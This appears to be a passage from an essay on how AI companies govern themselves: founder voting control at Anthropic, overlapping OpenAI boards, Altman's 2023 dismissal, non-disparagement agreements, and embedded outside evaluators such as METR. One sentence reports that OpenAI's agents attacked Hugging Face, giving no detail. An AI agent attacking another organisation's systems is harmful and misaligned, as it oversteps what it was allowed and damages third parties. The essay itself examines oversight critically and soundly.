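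So far the companies have given mostly close to home. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reports that the OpenAI Foundation's first large round went to 208 US nonprofits, for work such as training young people and supporting veterans' mental health. In November 2026 Anthropic pledged $50 million for nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area. New philanthropists often start locally. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced work on AI forecasts for smallholder farmers and says it wants to help "communities worldwide".

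People can also benefit from AI by using it, and free chatbots may help more people than the grants do. But use is uneven. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that about 25% of working-age people in the global North were using generative AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in the global South, and that the gap had widened during the year. These percentages are probably out of date, because AI use has grown quickly since. People also need an internet connection to use a chatbot, and the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimated that 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025.

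Ownership is far more concentrated than use. According to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026), Anthropic's seven founders held about 1.69 billion shares before the listing, twice as many as the fund for the public holds. If they keep their pledge, they will have about 340 million left, less than half as many as the fund.

Anthropic and OpenAI also decide what counts as a benefit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, describes a Silicon Valley bubble whose members "really think that what they’re doing is for the good of humanity". She adds that people inside it may not ask the right questions about how to measure public benefit (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). Niebuhr called this fault intellectual pride, and a company can have it while giving away billions. Someone who has lost a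 job might rather have a say in how fast companies automate work than a grant for retraining.

### Who can overrule the leaders

Anthropic describes its Long-Term Benefit Trust as a body of independent trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic says on the cover of its prospectus that the trust generally has the authority to elect and remove a majority of the directors. The trust is weaker than this suggests. Ortutay reports that the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. Shareholders elect another three, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes, so they can choose all three. The trust nominates the seventh director, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders are likely to control.

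The founders can't form a majority without at least one director whom the trust elected or nominated, and the trust can't form one that the founders' committee opposes. This does limit the founders, but Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, points out that the trustees can't direct the company's everyday decisions. If the trustees dislike what the directors do, they can only try to replace them, and may not be able to replace a majority.

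The founders' votes also don't depend on how much of the company they own. Sataua reports that a founder who keeps just 2% of the shares they held at the listing can still help decide how to cast the 50.1%. A founder could therefore give away 98% of those shares and still have a say in controlling the company. Anthropic announced its public benefit fund on 18 October and published the terms of the founders' controlling vote eight days later.

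Anthropic could answer that control protects the mission from shareholders who care only about profit. Gadinis gives the example of Twitter, whose directors had little choice but to accept Elon Musk's high offer in 2022, whatever they thought of him as an owner. Founders of many technology companies also keep special voting rights, usually without a trust to limit them. Anthropic created the trust in 2023, three years before it set up the fund, while Niebuhr's account predicts the opposite order.

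But Anthropic could have protected its mission from shareholders without giving the founders the votes. Giving the 50.1% to the trust would have protected the company from a takeover just as well. The trustees include experienced people such as Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, who Anthropic (2026) announced had joined them in January 2026. The founders set up the trust because they thought their own judgment needed a check, even though they may think, perhaps rightly, that they understand AI better than the trustees do.

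OpenAI's arrangement gives the outside body more formal power, since the foundation appoints and can remove every director of the company. But the two boards have almost the same members. *OpenAI Report Card* counts 11 directors on the foundation's board, and all but Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano also sit on the company's board. The 2025 agreement with California's attorney general required the foundation to add one director who isn't on the company's board within a year, and it appointed Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, about six weeks before the deadline.

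Christiano has warned about AI takeover for years, so a company that wanted a docile director would not have picked him. His appointment did come at a convenient time, soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which is why the critics call it a public relations move. A better complaint is that he is only one of 11 directors. The nine directors who sit on both boards have to judge, as officers of a charity, their own work as directors of a business. Two of those nine, who joined in July 2026, are bank executives.

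The critics also say that Altman has personal stakes worth more than $2 billion in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. They say that he, Brockman and another director own shares in Cerebras, a chipmaker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI. Such contracts can be good for OpenAI, especially if directors with no stake approve them. But as directors share more of these interests, fewer of them can approve contracts independently.

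Google DeepMind has no comparable outside body. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's founders had spent years asking Google for an independent legal structure and that Google had refused. The founders reportedly wanted one partly because they thought no single company should control powerful AI.

### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned as chief executive within five days. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

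In their letter, the employees accused the directors of telling OpenAI's managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The employees plainly found this outrageous, yet OpenAI's promise to step aside for a careful rival implies much the same thing. If the mission is to benefit humanity rather than to preserve OpenAI, then OpenAI should fail in some circumstances.

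The employees had money at stake, because investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Niebuhr's double claim on loyalty describes their position well, because by signing they could defend both their shares and the mission. They also had better reasons to object. The directors hardly explained their decision, and an employee could honestly believe that a collapse would only hand the technology to Microsoft.

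There is mixed evidence for the common view that the dismissal was a fight between safety and profit. A law firm hired by OpenAI's new board concluded in March 2024 that the old board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the company's finances. Former directors testified in the 2026 trial that Altman had misled them. Distrust and safety are related explanations, though, because directors can't oversee safety if they can't rely on what the chief executive tells them.

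The episode counts against OpenAI on the control test. Its leaders had called the nonprofit's power to remove them a safeguard. When the nonprofit removed Altman, managers, employees and investors together reversed the decision within days. The directors may have used their power badly, but Altman's return showed future directors that legal authority gives them little power if everyone in the company can walk out.

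### Criticism and disloyalty

A few weeks before the dismissal, Altman complained about an academic paper, co-written by the director Helen Toner, that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with Anthropic's. In an email that The New York Times later described, he told colleagues that criticism from a board member carried a lot of weight and that the paper was damaging while regulators were investigating the company. He had a point about the timing, but a director of a charity devoted to humanity is supposed to say when the charity falls short, and Altman judged her paper by its effect on the company.

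In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing OpenAI employees would lose shares they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. They also had to keep the promise secret. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign although he expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth.

Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to employees' shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to take the shares back. Executives do sign papers without reading them closely, so his signature doesn't prove he was lying. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares, and it released former employees from the promise. Its leaders abandoned the policy only after the press found out, and then within days, which suggests they could not easily have defended it.

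OpenAI gave departing staff a strong financial reason not to disparage it. Companies commonly ask departing staff not to disparage them, but most don't claim that their product could end civilisation. If OpenAI believed its own warnings, it was discouraging the people best able to tell the public about a danger, those who had just left. This is among the best evidence that OpenAI put its own interest first, because the rule protected the company's reputation and it is hard to see how it helped anyone else.

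Anthropic did something similar on a smaller scale. In July 2024 its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that some severance agreements had included promises not to disparage the company. He said that these terms conflicted with Anthropic's mission, that the company was removing them, and that it would not enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns. Anthropic had begun removing them in June, after OpenAI's non-disparagement terms caused a scandal.

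That same June, *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public* (Burga, 2024) reported on an open letter by current and former staff of the two companies. The 13 signatories argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would not change this. They asked companies to stop forbidding criticism about risks, to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with regulators, and not to punish people who go public after other methods fail. They wrote that whistleblower laws usually cover reports of illegal acts, and that many of the dangers they feared were not illegal. California's SB 53 has since extended protection to some reports of such dangers.

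In February 2026 critics resigned from both companies within days of each other. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, published a letter saying that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions there. In The New York Times, Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company's plans for advertising. She might not have dared to speak so freely under OpenAI's old rules.

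That month, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed an executive who opposed its plan to allow sexual conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her departure was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. She denied the accusation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and they can learn little from a few public cases about the employees who object privately and stay.

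The mission can also make employees more willing to object. It attracts people who take it seriously, and they can cite it against their managers, as Google's employees did when they opposed its Pentagon contract. Niebuhr mainly saw that ideals make members loyal, but at these companies they have also produced many of the best-informed critics.

### Inspectors inside the companies

The best recent evidence against Niebuhr's prediction is the companies' work with outside evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, the kind of access its own employees have. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research,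 Transluce and Goodfire. All four groups publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Both companies have given up some power by giving away information. If METR's staff find something at Anthropic that would hurt the share price, Anthropic cannot stop them from reporting it. A company that wanted only the appearance of oversight could have kept a veto over what METR reports, since most of its customers would never have noticed. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish, so the METR agreement is not yet its normal practice.

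Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The METR staff have similar access, but they can't enforce their findings. A bank examiner works for a government that can fine the bank or order it to stop a practice. METR can tell the public that a model is dangerous, but Anthropic can still release it. The evaluators also depend on the companies to invite them, so they may worry about losing access if a report is too harsh.

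Batson's volunteers accepted a coin toss and then fudged the result. A company could similarly agree to publication and then use redactions or delays to withhold whatever matters. OpenAI's terms allow more room for this than Anthropic's. Both companies could reduce suspicion by letting evaluators say how much text the company removed and whether they thought the removal was justified.

If an evaluator publishes a damaging report and the company then postpones a release and renews the agreement, we will have good evidence that the company has accepted some outside control. The agreements are only a few weeks old, so for now they are better evidence of openness than of control.

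### Whether guardians can harm the mission

Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School object to the assumption that giving outsiders more control serves the mission. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, their paper, examines companies in which independent guardians can overrule investors. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, reports that Fried and Reiter know of only three such companies: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic.

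When the consumer goods company Unilever bought the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board that would protect the brand's social mission and choose its own successors. In 2021 the board announced that it would not renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel. Boycotts and lawsuits followed, state pension funds sold Unilever shares, and Unilever lost billions in market value. In 2022, against the board's wishes, Unilever gave the Israeli company a permanent right to sell the ice cream in Israel and Israeli-controlled territories. Unilever later split off its ice cream business.

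Fried and Reiter see the same pattern at OpenAI in 2023. The directors thought Altman could not be trusted to run a safe company. They dismissed him, but he returned in a stronger position, the directors who worried most about safety lost their seats, and several safety researchers left. Fried concludes that the guardians achieved "the exact opposite of their mission". He adds that neither Ilya Sutskever nor Mira Murati set up a guardian when they left OpenAI and founded their own companies.

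This is a useful warning, but three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and one of the three has not yet failed. We also don't know what would have happened at OpenAI if the directors had done nothing. Some of the researchers might have left anyway, and a board that knew it could not trust the chief executive would not really have been protecting the mission.

The OpenAI case may also show that guardians have too little power. The directors could dismiss Altman but could not keep the employees, the investors or Microsoft on their side. In Niebuhr's terms, they had authority but not enough power to counterbalance the people they were supposed to restrain. Better judgment would have helped too, since they might have kept more of the staff's support if they had explained themselves.

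Fried thinks Anthropic's trust is the better model because, under the rules in June 2026, a supermajority of investors could abolish it. He expects the trustees to push the company gently and to back down if investors strongly object. That would prevent a conflict like the one at Ben & Jerry's. But investors will object most strongly when the mission could cost them the most money, which is when it most needs trustees to defend it. A trust that always backs down then can improve small decisions but will fail to protect the mission in large ones.

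The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more success in 2025 because OpenAI could not dismiss them, and their offices would not lose staff if its employees resigned. Embedded evaluators would have some of the same independence if a law required companies to admit them, as Amodei has proposed, and if a regulator could act on what they found.
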